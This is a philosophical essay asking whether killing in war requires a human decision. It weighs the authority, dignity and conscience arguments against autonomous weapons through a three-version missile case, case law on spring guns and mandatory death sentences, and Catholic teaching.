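# Whether taking a human life requires a human decision

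## What the question asks

Many people who accept that killing is sometimes justified, in war or in defence of others, also believe that lethal force against a person is permissible only if a human being decides to use it, even where a machine would have chosen the same target. This principle is the human-decision requirement. Philosophers and lawyers have argued over it since the mid-2000s, mostly because of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional arms.

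Three versions of one case isolate the principle's claim. In each, a missile kills an enemy fighter during a war as he crosses a field to rejoin his unit. He is a lawful target, and nothing about him makes it wrong to kill him. The versions differ only in who or what decides to kill him. The missile, the moment of death and the damage to everything nearby are the same.

- (a) A conscientious soldier decides. She studies the screen, asks herself whether this killing is right, concludes that it is, and fires. Had she concluded otherwise she would have held her fire, and the death will stay with her.
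- (b) A soldier without conscience decides. He knows the rules, checks that the man falls within them, and fires. Whether the killing is right or wrong is of no concern to him, before or afterwards.
- (c) A machine decides. That morning an officer switched it on to attack any enemy fighters it detected in the area. Its sensors and software pick out this man and launch the missile. Nobody had him in mind.

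Does anything morally important differ between the three cases? Someone who finds no difference has no reason to require a human decision. Someone who objects only to the machine thinks a human decision matters regardless of what the person making it thinks or feels. Someone who objects to both the machine and soldier (b) seems to care about conscience, and to use "human" as a rough stand-in for it. Someone could even find soldier (b) the worst of the three, on the view that his indifference is a kind of contempt, of which a machine is incapable.

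The case is artificial, but it is useful because it holds performance constant. If the human-decision requirement is a principle about killing rather than a forecast of how well machines will perform, it should still apply when the performance is identical. The case leaves out the wider effects of a policy of arming machines, such as mistakes elsewhere or wars that start more easily. It also fixes only what happened, not what might have happened. Soldier (a) could have spared the man for a reason that neither of the others would have noticed.

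### "Can they do it?" and "should they do it?"

In 2013 the lawyer Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons. His 2017 paper, *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, usefully separates two questions about these weapons, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?"

"Can they do it?" is about lawful targeting. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to call off attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. Heyns does not require machines to be perfect, since people fall well short of that. He imagines experts comparing the results of attacks and trying to tell which were carried out by humans and which by machines. He also includes legal accountability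 in this question because, in his view, a state violates the right to life when nobody can be held accountable for an unlawful death. He expects machines to meet the targeting rules in more and more situations as the technology improves. People who object only on these grounds have what he calls a pragmatic objection, which better engineering or law could remove.

The question "Should they do it?" arises once a machine has passed that test. Suppose the missile hits someone whom the law allows soldiers to kill. Heyns asks whether it still matters, all else being equal, that an algorithm and not a person decided to launch, and he thinks it does. His version of the question separates humans from machines, while the three deciders above also distinguish among humans. He writes that machines have no understanding of the importance of life and acknowledges that "some humans also lack these qualities".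 He replies that a machine by its nature can never have them, and much of his case depends on whether that difference is enough.

The questions "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" partly overlap. The legal test for excessive civilian harm relies on common sense, good faith and the judgement of a reasonable commander. If only a being with values of its own can apply such a test, no machine will ever be able to, and the moral doubt is also a technical one. The missile case avoids this problem by assuming that the machine reached the correct answer. The human-decision requirement still belongs to "should they do it?", because an argument based on machine error supports human control only while machines make those errors.

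### The terms

The definition of an autonomous weapon is in dispute. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sort the proposals into a "standard" view and a "demanding" one. Under the standard definition, as worded by the United States Department of Defense, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. This covers systems that operators watch and can override, as well as landmines and missile interceptors that armies have had for decades. In 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on a similar definition of lethal autonomous weapons, with the added condition that the attack results in loss of life. Demanding definitions require more, such as an artificial agent that changes its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, or, in a British military definition since withdrawn, a grasp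 of "higher-level intent and direction".

Lundgren and Wood reject the demanding view partly because it settles later arguments in advance. They take agency to imply the ability to take responsibility, which no existing or foreseeable weapon has. They also note that the standard wording, read literally, covers a combat dog and even a soldier, who also selects and engages targets without further input, so they add that the system must be machine-based. In the missile case, both the machine and soldier (b) can act without further instructions, so any moral difference between them must come from something else.

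The word "decides" in the standard view also needs defining. A machine decides to kill when its processing settles that a particular person will be the target at a particular moment. This doesn't require reflection or a choice made for reasons, so even a landmine decides in this sense. The machine in the case is not a moral agent, meaning a being that can act on moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does.

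The moral status at issue in a killing is the victim's. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. People refrain from wounding a person for that person's sake, whereas they refrain from slashing a painting for the sake of those who value it. On many accounts, human adults have full moral status, which brings a presumption against killing them that is strong enough to forbid killing one person to save several others. Extreme circumstances may override the presumption, perhaps when a very large number of lives are at stake, but even then there is something to regret.

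Dignity is a narrower concept than moral status. The word once meant rank or bearing, and it keeps some of that sense in ordinary speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, "human dignity" in law and philosophy usually means a basic worth that all persons share equally and that grounds duties or rights. The part that matters for killing is the ban on treating anyone as a mere thing. In *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, Haiden (2025) writes that whatever has dignity has moral status, but some beings may have moral status without dignity. Many people would put animals in that group.

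A person is liable to be killed when, through conduct or role, he has lost the ordinary claim not to be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* contrasts this with killing for the greater good. A murderous attacker has no right against being killed in those circumstances, so someone who kills him is not overriding his right to produce a better outcome overall. The attacker cannot complain of the harm or claim compensation for it, and he may not fight back. Some theorists think he forfeited a right he had, while others think the right never covered such a situation. The law of war is broader and allows commanders to target members of enemy forces for their status alone, without showing that each one poses an immediate threat.

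Liability makes the human-decision requirement harder to defend, because if the man in the field has no claim against being killed, it is unclear what he can still complain about. Heyns answers that permission to kill someone is not permission to kill him by any means. He cites the law on executions, where international standards forbid stoning and gas even if the death sentence is lawful. So a person can lose his claim to life and still have some claims about how he is killed. Heyns admits that the comparison is imperfect. Stoning is a different way of dying, whereas the man in the field dies by the same missile in all three versions.

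"Conscience" is the most ambiguous of these terms, because people use it for at least three things. It can mean the capacity to judge one's own acts as right or wrong and to be moved by that judgement. It can mean one exercise of that capacity, as when soldier (a) concludes that she may fire. And it can mean the feeling that follows, above all remorse. Coady (2023), in *The Significance and Complexity of Conscience*, finds a version of the last two in the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, for whom conscience urges or binds before an act and accuses after it. Coady resists reducing conscience to feeling alone or to judgement alone. "Conscience" without qualification is best kept for the capacity, since the missile case depends on it. Soldier (b) lacks the capacity altogether, which is different from failing to use it through fatigue or obedience.

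Coady thinks such a soldier could exist. A person might know well what is wrong, and why, yet be indifferent to it and feel no remorse, and Coady counts that as the absence of conscience. Some accounts describe psychopaths this way, though he notes that psychiatrists dispute the concept. Certain theories of moral language imply that such a soldier is impossible, because they hold that anyone who sincerely calls an act wrong must feel some motivation not to do it. Coady takes this to be a problem for the theories, not for the example. That seems right, since it is easy to imagine a man who can recite the rules and does not care about them.

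Having a conscience also doesn't guarantee being right. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn's conscience torments him for helping Jim escape from slavery, because he has absorbed the morals of a slave-owning society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience* uses the episode to show that conscience has no fixed moral content and judges conduct by whatever principles a person holds. Soldier (a) therefore has two advantages by stipulation: she consulted her conscience, and it gave her the correct answer.

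### How strong the requirement is

People who say that a human must decide may mean claims of very different strength. The strongest is an absolute ban, which Haiden describes, before criticising it, as the position that machines should not have the power to end human life "no matter the circumstances". Under this ban, a machine may not kill a fighter even if it would spare ten villagers whom a human attack on the same fighter would have killed.

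A weaker claim is that killing without a human decision is a serious wrong, but one that other considerations can outweigh. The presumption against killing a being with full moral status is similar, since it is outweighed only in rare cases and regret remains even then. The lives of ten villagers might be enough to outweigh the wrong, or it might take a thousand. This version avoids the most uncomfortable result of the absolute bar, but its defenders have to say how many lives a human decision is worth, and it is hard to see how they would arrive at a figure.

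Another version requires a human decision but allows people to make it long before the attack, when they program the weapon or send it out. On a generous reading, the officer who switched on the machine that morning has already met this requirement, and case (c) breaks no rule.

How strict the requirement is and when the human must decide are separate questions, and Heyns is strict on the first but flexible on the second. He would keep the ban on fully autonomous weapons even if they came to save many lives, and he compares it to the ban on torture, which is close to absolute. Yet he requires human deliberation only "somewhere in the decision-making loop", not at every release of force. He even thinks programming the weapon might suffice, provided that people keep a real power to override it. A principle can therefore look very strict but forbid rather little, depending on what counts as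 a human decision. Diplomats discuss that question as "meaningful human control".

### The missing premise

The claim that human life has a special moral status does not by itself imply that only a human being may decide to end it, though supporters often infer the second claim from the first. The first is about the person who dies, and the second is about whoever does the killing. Someone can fully accept the first and still think that the machine in case (c) did nothing worse than the soldiers did.

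A patient's life matters greatly during surgery, yet few people infer from this that the surgeon must be human; they ask whether a robot operates better. By contrast, Heyns suggests that people would refuse to accept computers as judges in criminal trials, even if lawyers could not tell their rulings from those of human judges. The patient and the defendant have the same moral status, so their status cannot explain why a machine seems acceptable in the hospital but not in the courtroom.

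The theory of moral status does not show that a human must make the decision either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reasons that come with full moral status as impartial, meaning that they bind every moral agent, and gives a human being and an intelligent Martian as examples. These reasons do not reserve the decision to kill for humans. They bind the people who built the machine and switched it on, but not the machine itself, which is not a moral agent and has no duties. If the duty of those people is only to avoid killing anyone who is not liable to be killed, they fulfil it by using a machine that hits only people who are liable.

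Haiden makes the same separation between what gives human beings dignity and which property of a machine violates it. He proposes consciousness as the answer to both. People have subjective experience and machines have none, so in his view the objection to autonomous weapons is an objection to non-conscious things killing conscious ones. This is a sensible diagnosis of the intuition, but it does not show why the killer must be conscious, even if the person killed matters because he is conscious.

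The human-decision requirement needs a further premise that connects the victim's worth to the nature of the killer, and its supporters offer three. The argument from authority is that people may kill only if they apply their own minds to the decision, so they have no power to kill that they could hand to a machine. The argument from dignity is that a machine cannot recognise a person as a person, so letting it decide whether someone dies treats him as a mere thing. The argument from conscience is that whoever takes a life must be able to judge whether the act is right or wrong and bear the moral burden of it afterwards.

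These premises lead to different conclusions about soldier (b). He may meet the standard of authority, since he has the legal standing to fire and he considered the rules. It is unclear whether he meets the standard of dignity, because he can see that his target is a person but does not care. He fails the standard of conscience as completely as the machine does.

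## The view that authority to kill cannot be handed to a machine

People who argue from authority think that the power to kill is like a judge's power to pass sentence. A judge may ask a clerk to research the law, and even to draft the judgment, but she must decide the sentence herself. If she has not, nobody has lawfully sentenced the defendant. In their view, the officer in case (c) did wrong by switching on the machine and leaving it to choose whom to kill, even though the man it killed was a lawful target.

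### Asaro's argument

The fullest version comes from Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. Peter Asaro is a philosopher of technology who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that since 2009 has pressed states to discuss a ban. He does not number his premises, but the argument comes down to this:

1. Anyone with authority to start lethal force has a duty to consider, in each case, whether using it is legally and morally justified.
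2. An automated process cannot carry out that duty.
3. The authority can pass only to someone who can carry out the duty attached to it.
4. So nobody can delegate the authority to an automated process.

Asaro's argument does not depend on how well the machine performs. Even if a machine could tell fighters from civilians better than any soldier, he would have it advise the soldier, and a person would still have to review its choice before anyone died. He therefore counts a weapon as autonomous if it carries out either the "target" or the "engage" step of an attack without direct human control. These are two of the six steps into which the United States Air Force divides an attack (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess).

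Asaro takes the first premise from the law of war. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause serious enough harm, would cause it directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. A man firing a rifle from his doorway may be fighting for the enemy or defending his family against a massacre, in which case he is still a protected civilian. Asaro notes that the Red Cross calls these tests guidelines because someone has to interpret them. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is even less mechanical, because neither has a fixed value and commanders partly settle the values as they judge. He concludes that the law requires combatants to think about the harm an attack will do, which is different from requiring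 them to reach the correct output.

An obvious objection is that an assumption in an old rule is weak evidence of a prohibition. The people who drafted the Geneva Conventions assumed that human beings would do the fighting, because nothing else could. Early highway codes were likewise written for human drivers, and few people infer that those codes settled the question of self-driving cars. Asaro does have evidence that some commanders understand the rule as he does. He quotes Brian Burridge, who commanded the Royal Air Force in Iraq from 2003 to 2005, describing an expectation that the human at the end of the chain makes the last assessment. But that expectation was about good practice at a time when the alternative was a much cruder machine.

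Asaro defends the second premise with two arguments, the weaker of which is about capability. He writes that computers follow fixed instructions and that no known system can weigh incompatible readings of a law and learn something from each. That claim was safer in 2012 than it is now, when language models routinely produce arguments on both sides of a legal question. It also suits his purpose poorly, since a better machine would refute it. Asaro recognizes this and, like Heyns, treats whether machines can do it and whether they should as separate questions.

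His other defence is that human judgement is "constitutive of the system of justice". He understands due process as a right to appeal to human understanding when questioning the rules or their application to one's own case. A computer that always reached the judge's verdict would not satisfy this right, because the defendant would have nobody to persuade. This is a reasonable account of courts, but it is hard to apply to the battlefield. The man crossing the field gets no hearing from soldier (a) either. He cannot question the rule that makes him a target, and does not know that anyone is applying it. If due process required a hearing for him, all three versions of the killing would violate it.

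The comparison with courts also makes the principle very broad. Asaro says similar arguments might apply to automated arrest, deportation, foreclosure and denial of healthcare. On that view, killing is only the gravest case under a general rule about officials who override people's rights. Someone who thinks taking a life is special will want a further reason.

For the third premise, he looks at military command. Authority runs from the commander-in-chief down to the private, and at every level a responsible person holds that authority and is responsible for its use. A commander may delegate the duty to judge to a subordinate but must then oversee them. The chain can't extend to a machine, because it is not a responsible agent.

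The word "delegate" is a problem for this view because authority can only be delegated to an agent. An officer can delegate to a sergeant but not to a bullet, so if the machine is only a very elaborate bullet, the officer has delegated nothing to it. If it is enough of an agent to receive authority, the view has to explain why it should be refused. I think Asaro's argument survives if it is restated as an objection to what the officer failed to do. The officer had a duty to consider whether to kill a particular person, and that person died without anyone having considered it. The machine's nature then matters only because the machine could not consider the question on the officer's behalf.

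Asaro requires a person in the loop who has time to deliberate, training and adequate information, and who is answerable for the result. He writes that someone who sits before a screen approving a stream of targets under pressure "may be no better than an automaton", and he blames the people who design such a post. Soldier (b) meets these requirements, since he is trained and informed, takes the time to check the rules, and could be tried in court if he broke them. Yet Asaro ends by calling it immoral to kill without "human reason, judgement, and compassion", and soldier (b) has no compassion. Asaro also writes that the law needs a human being as a legal agent, independently of any moral requirement that this person be a moral agent. Soldier (b) therefore satisfies Asaro's legal requirement but not his closing moral one.

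### Heyns's version

Heyns thinks people cannot give a machine the authority to kill unthinkingly, because they never had that authority themselves. Similarly, a thief cannot pass on good title to a stolen car. Asaro thinks people do have a real authority to kill, but that it does not transfer to a machine because the machine cannot bear the duties that come with it.

Human rights treaties forbid the "arbitrary" taking of life, and he also concludes that any killing without human deliberation is arbitrary, however accurate. In his view, a person has to consider the particular case and "sign off" on the need for force, because each decision to kill crosses a new threshold.

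As Heyns explains, however, a killing in combat normally counts as arbitrary when it breaks the law of war. The killing in the missile case breaks none of the familiar rules, so Heyns needs an additional rule that a human must deliberate. He takes that rule from Asaro, with some support from the Martens Clause, which appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that treaties don't cover. Calling the killing arbitrary therefore states the conclusion without giving an independent reason to accept it.

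In ordinary speech "arbitrary" also means capricious, and a machine might seem less capricious than a person because it applies the same standard to everyone. Heyns answers that situations in war rarely repeat, so a consistent rule may be too blunt. He adds that consistency is not a virtue in itself, since genocide is also consistent. Both points are fair, but a rule's bluntness matters because it leads to killings that a closer look would have prevented, and in the missile case, by assumption, a closer look would have changed nothing.

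### Catholic teaching

The Catholic Church bases a similar prohibition on the sanctity of life, the doctrine that human life is sacred because it comes from God and that nobody may deliberately destroy an innocent person. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries in June 2024 that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." According to *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024), a report published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, he also said that decisions "must always be left to the human person".

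The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on artificial intelligence that Francis approved, repeats his sentence and gives as its reason that autonomous weapons lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision-making". It later states that only the human person can be morally responsible. Like Asaro's second premise, this objection concerns what a machine is, so better targeting would not answer it.

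Other objections in the note are predictions about consequences. Autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which works against the principle that war must be a last resort in legitimate self-defence, and they may set off an arms race. Francis also complained that remote control had dulled people's sense of the devastation that weapons cause and of their own responsibility for it. This criticism applies even when a human makes the decision, as a drone pilot does for every strike.

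In his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* (May 2026), Pope Leo XIV argues that moral judgement involves "conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person", so nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops, which quotes the passage in its guide to the encyclical, sees the underlying fault as removing life-and-death decisions from human moral agency. Leo's reasons draw on conscience and dignity as well as authority. His conclusion covers any irreversible decision, so it would also apply to some medical and judicial ones.

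The sanctity of life suggests another argument for the non-delegation premise. If life belongs to God, people who kill in legitimate defence are using a limited permission, which may not be theirs to pass on. The Vatican does not make this argument in its paragraphs on warfare, and it may be right not to, because a strict ban on passing on the permission would also stop an officer from leaving the decision to a sergeant. To allow the sergeant and exclude the machine, the argument has to return to moral judgement, which the machine lacks.

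The Church also limits when anyone may use force. Catholic News Service's *What Pope Leo thinks about 'just war' theory* reports that the encyclical questions whether the just war framework, the Church's centuries-old conditions for fighting a war, is still valid in modern warfare. A Catholic who concludes that a particular war is unjust will condemn the killing in all three versions of the missile case, even soldier (a)'s, because her careful decision does not give her authority that her side never had.

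### Spring guns and other traps

Asaro wrote partly in reply to the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who had called the requirement of a human decision a moral principle "that one either accepts or does not". He answered that the law already contains this requirement. Courts dealt with unattended killing devices long before robots existed, so his claim can be checked against older cases.

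In the 1828 English case *Bird v. Holbrook*, a man had set up a spring gun, a firearm triggered by a wire, after thieves stole flowers from the walled garden where he grew valuable tulips. He posted no warning because he wanted to catch the thief. A nineteen-year-old climbed the wall in daylight to fetch a neighbour's escaped peahen, and the gun badly wounded his leg. The court held the owner liable. Chief Justice Best called it inhuman to set such a gun without notice. Justice Burrough reasoned that the owner could not have arrested this trespasser even if he had been there, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

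Burrough objected that the spring gun did something its owner had no right to do. Best objected to the secrecy, and eight years earlier another English court had refused damages to a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in the wood he entered. Neither objection concerns the absence of a person to decide whether to shoot. By the time Best and Burrough ruled, Parliament had made it a crime to set spring guns, except inside a house at night to protect it. It thus allowed an unattended gun where a householder was most likely to be justified in shooting.

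*Katko v. Briney*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided in 1971, is the best-known American case. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders kept breaking into. They boarded it up, put up no-trespassing signs and finally wired a shotgun to a bedroom door. Marvin Katko broke in to look for old bottles and jars, opened the door and was shot in the leg. The court upheld a $30,000 award against the couple because the law values human safety above property rights. An owner may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure to protect an unoccupied building from a thief who threatens nobody. The Brineys would have been just as liable if Edward had waited behind the door and pulled the trigger himself.

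The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, makes this a rule. An owner may not use a mechanical device to do what he could not lawfully do in person, but he is not liable for the injury if the intruder was in fact someone he could lawfully have shot had he been present. Applied to the missile case, the rule supports letting the machine kill, since a soldier on the spot could lawfully have killed the same man.

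The California Supreme Court refused to extend this tort rule to criminal law in *People v. Ceballos* (1974). After a burglary, a man living above his garage rigged a pistol to fire when anyone opened the garage door. It shot an unarmed sixteen-year-old in the face. The court upheld the man's conviction for assault with a deadly weapon and gave two reasons for not applying the rule. The first, an argument from error, was that such devices endanger children, firefighters and police officers. The second was that a person who is present may realise deadly force is unnecessary, whereas deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion".

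This comes closest to what Asaro needs. Mercy means sparing someone whom one was entitled to harm, so it cannot be read, as discretion can, as another safeguard against mistakes. Heyns makes the same point about war, arguing that a human attack must be permitted by law and then judged warranted by a person, and that an autonomous weapon removes the second requirement. Even so, *Ceballos* is weak support. The court added that the man would have lost under the tort rule anyway, because the burglary did not threaten anyone with death or serious injury. He was also defending property at home, where the law expects restraint that it does not expect of soldiers attacking enemy fighters.

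The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines draws a distinction that fits this view, but gives a different reason for the ban. It bans mines set off by a person's presence or contact, but not similar charges that a soldier detonates by command, so the same explosive can be lawful or unlawful depending on whether a soldier detonates it. The reason given in the preamble is that mines kill and maim civilians, especially children. That reason would not apply to a mine that could recognise and spare a child, although the treaty would still ban it.

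### The hijacked airliner

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that allowed the minister of defence to order the air force to shoot down a passenger plane if someone meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. Several people who flew often, including lawyers and a pilot, challenged the provision in the Federal Constitutional Court, which struck it down in February 2006. The court held that the federal parliament had no power to authorise the armed forces to do this. It also held that shooting down the plane would violate the right to life and the dignity of the innocent people on board, because the state would be using their deaths as a means of saving others.

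A very senior human official was to make this decision, but the court objected that no official may make it, however carefully. The judges discussed error, since a minister would have only minutes to decide and might have poor information about what was happening in the cabin. But the principle did not depend on the risk of error, and they applied it even to passengers who might have had only a short time to live anyway.

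The court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board, since they would be suffering the consequences of their own choices. In terms of liability, the attackers had lost their claim not to be killed, while the passengers had kept theirs. The ruling concerns who may be killed, and it supports Heyns in one limited respect, because a state with no authority to kill the passengers cannot acquire it by programming an air-defence system to kill them. It does not support him in the case of the man in the field, whom the state is entitled to kill.

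### Mandatory death sentences

Heyns's own legal analogy is better. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court set aside the death penalty as states then imposed it, largely because juries had so much freedom that their choices looked random. North Carolina responded by making death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson had waited in a car while others robbed a shop and one of them killed the cashier. He was convicted, and the new law required that he be sentenced to death.

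In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down the state's automatic death sentence for first-degree murder by five votes to four. Three justices gave several reasons in the leading opinion. American society had largely abandoned automatic death sentences. Juries that thought death too harsh would refuse to convict, so the death penalty would still be applied arbitrarily. The law also left no room to consider the offender's character or the circumstances of the offence, and so treated convicted people as members of "a faceless, undifferentiated mass".

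The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the main treaty on civil and political rights, reached a similar view in 2000. Eversley Thompson had complained to it (communication 806/1998) about his mandatory death sentence in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines for murdering a young girl. The committee found, with several members dissenting, that carrying out the sentence would take his life arbitrarily, because the sentence was based only on the category of crime, without regard to his personal circumstances or those of the offence. It also found that the government's power to pardon him afterwards did not remedy this.

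The risk of error plays some part in *Woodson*, where the justices wanted greater reliability because death is irreversible. But the main reason in both decisions is the lack of individual consideration, which is not quite the same as the absence of a human judge. Human jurors had heard the evidence against Woodson and human legislators had chosen the penalty, but no one had the power to consider whether he in particular should die. The judges in these cases assumed that a human would do this, and had no occasion to consider whether a machine could.

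The American cases also complicate Heyns's use of "arbitrary". The Supreme Court objected in 1972 to human judgement with too little guidance and in 1976 to a rule that left no room for judgement. It accepted laws under which juries decide individual cases within set criteria. If the same model applied to war, a person would have to exercise guided discretion over each killing, and much ordinary soldiering does not meet that standard.

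### Whether the officer had already decided

A defender of autonomous weapons can accept that lethal force requires human deliberation and reply that it took place in case (c). The officer knew that enemy fighters were crossing the area, considered whether to attack them, and switched on the machine. On this view, the machine carried out the officer's decision, so the officer delegated nothing.

Asaro and Heyns concede part of this. Asaro compares precision weapons with cruise control and autopilot, where people hold the operator responsible for choosing to engage the system. Heyns says that when an operator sends a weapon into terrain with no civilians, the operator has already made the legal judgements about whom the attack may harm. He takes a similar view of weapons that use facial recognition, where the programmer chose the target, though he adds that a long delay between launch and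 attack might change his conclusion.

Asaro and Heyns's best response comes from the mandatory-death-sentence cases. North Carolina's legislators had also deliberated before deciding what should happen to murderers as a class, but the court held that this was no substitute for considering Woodson himself. The officer likewise decided what should happen to any fighter who came along. Heyns describes this as deciding to kill "in advance, in the abstract", without the full picture that will exist when the weapon fires.

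But a prisoner is in custody, the court has months to think, and it can choose prison instead. His sentence is also supposed to reflect what he personally deserves, whereas soldiers may attack members of enemy forces because of their membership alone. When soldier (b) checks that the man falls within the rules and fires, he too is applying a general category, and the law does not require a more individual judgment.

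Asaro's duty requires a considered decision in "each and every use of force". It does not require attention to each person, which would rule out most bombardment. A commander who shells a wood where an enemy company has camped does not consider the men individually, but she has made a considered decision, since she knows that the company is there and has decided to attack it now. An officer who switches on a machine over the same wood for ten minutes knows almost as much. If the machine stays on for a month, the officer cannot know who will come, what they will be doing, or whether there will still be any reason to kill them.

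The reply therefore succeeds for some uses of autonomous weapons and fails for others. A person can meet a duty to deliberate more or less fully, depending on how much they knew about the attack that followed, so Asaro's argument does not support the ban he wants on every weapon that selects or engages targets by itself. It does count against the officer with the month-long patrol, and more strongly against a soldier who lays a mine and dies years before someone steps on it.

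## The view that a machine's decision to kill violates dignity

Asaro's argument concerns a duty of the officer who switched on the machine, and it could hold even if the man in the field had no complaint of his own. According to the arguments from dignity, he does have a complaint, because leaving his death to a machine violates his worth as a person, even though a soldier could lawfully have killed him.

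The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher denied in 2016 that soldiers can have this complaint. In his view only civilians' dignity is at stake, because soldiers are players in the game of war. Zając rejects this in *No Right To Mercy* (2020), although he defends autonomous weapons and takes much else from Birnbacher. The law of war forbids perfidy, such as pretending to surrender and then shooting the enemy who comes forward. The same bullet could lawfully have killed that enemy a minute earlier, so people can wrong a legitimate target by how they come to kill him. Perfidy is a closer parallel to the missile case than Heyns's example of stoning, though not an exact one, since the ban also keeps soldiers willing to accept surrenders.

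Zając asks anyone making one of these arguments to specify what the wrong is, who suffers it and how the machine causes it. Otherwise, calling the killing a violation of dignity only restates that it was wrong.

### The target as data

Heyns's argument from objectification comes down to this:

1. Nobody may treat a person as a mere thing, whether as a tool or as something of no value.
2. A machine handles the people it detects only as data and has no grasp of what it means to take a life.
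3. So anyone who lets a machine decide whom to kill treats those people as mere things.

Heyns writes that the target becomes "an object that has to be destroyed", and that the target's death is indistinguishable from that of anyone else in range. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by the political scientists Rosert and Sauer, expresses the same idea by calling the target a "data point". It advises campaigners for a ban to lead with the dignity argument instead of their usual complaint that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters. Better machines might overcome that complaint, which also suggests that machines may attack fighters freely.

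The step from the second premise to the conclusion is weak. A machine that understands nothing does not treat anyone as a person or as a thing, any more than a rockfall does. Only the officer could be treating the man in the field as a thing, and nothing in case (c) shows that the officer does. The officer may have chosen the machine because it was less likely to hit the villagers. Nor does the officer use the man as a tool. That description fit the passengers on the hijacked airliner, but here the officer gains only the end of the threat the man poses.

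Zając objects that soldiers who kill lawfully respond to the danger someone poses, and until that person surrenders or falls wounded, his other qualities cannot change their response. Human troops disregard those qualities as much as machines would. Zając even expects machines to do so less, because a robot has no life of its own to protect and can take risks to capture an enemy whom a frightened soldier would shoot.

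Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, raised a related problem in 2018, writing in a personal capacity on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Critics of autonomous weapons often borrow their language from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that people have a worth beyond any price because they can govern themselves by moral principles. Pop points out that a bullet destroys this ability no matter who fires it, and she could find no explanation of why autonomous weapons offend against it more than rifles or air strikes do.

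One possible explanation comes from what happens to armies that kill by category. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue that systems for killing suppress differences between individuals, including those that might show someone should be spared. They draw on colonial warfare, including the Second Boer War, in which British columns cleared guerrilla country in drives organised like a sporting shoot and measured success by the weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. They argue that autonomous weapons reproduce this way of killing and sometimes intensify it.

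This answers Pop, because it identifies something that a machine with sensors and target categories encourages and a rifle does not. But the Boer War was so terrible for women and children because the British swept up people who were not liable to attack, whereas the man in the field is liable and the machine categorized him correctly. The British columns were also made up of human beings, and officers made decisions at every level. The history gives good reason to fear systems that sort people for killing, but little reason to think that a human decision keeps such systems decent.

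### What enemies owe each other

Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre" argues that some ways of fighting are wrong whatever they achieve, because anything one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject". Even killing someone can meet this standard if it responds to something about him, such as his firing a machine gun. Killing the gunner's wife and children to distract him would not meet it. Using a needlessly cruel weapon would also fail, because Nagel thinks such a weapon attacks the man and not just the soldier.

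The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this to autonomous weapons in 2016. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing an enemy respects him only within a relation between persons, in which the killer acknowledges what makes him a legitimate target.
2. A machine cannot take part in such a relation, because it is not a moral agent.
3. When a machine selects the target, no person does.
4. So the killing fails to respect the person killed.

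Sparrow himself doubts the third step. If the machine is only a tool, the relation is between the officer and the man in the field, and officers already launch weapons without knowing exactly whom they will kill. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller goes further, arguing that these weapons only carry out targeting rules that people have given them and make no decisions of their own. Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete, since engineers train such systems as well as program them, and the systems then make many calculations that nobody supervises. Schwarz and Renic replied to a longer critique by Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025).

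The third step would still fail if the machine were more capable. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that a machine probably breaks the link between officer and target only if it is a full moral agent. But such a machine could itself acknowledge the target, so the relation Sparrow wants would exist.

Zając attacks the first premise. He thinks the relation is missing from almost all modern combat, and sees no reason why an aggressor's victims should have to form a relation with him before they may fight back. This is a little unfair to Nagel, who doesn't require acquaintance or sympathy, only that the attack respond to something about its target. But the officer in case (c) seems to meet this requirement, because the instruction to attack enemy fighters responds to the fact that the man is one.

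Sparrow's second argument does not depend on whether the officer and the target stand in a relation. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, but most people regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt for him. What counts as mutilation depends partly on custom, though the duty not to show contempt for the dead is much more stable. Sparrow argues that, in the same way, most people already believe that sending a robot to kill someone expresses a profound disrespect for human life, and that this shared belief is enough to make it disrespectful. He concedes that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics of these weapons might like, but he thinks it can still justify a treaty.

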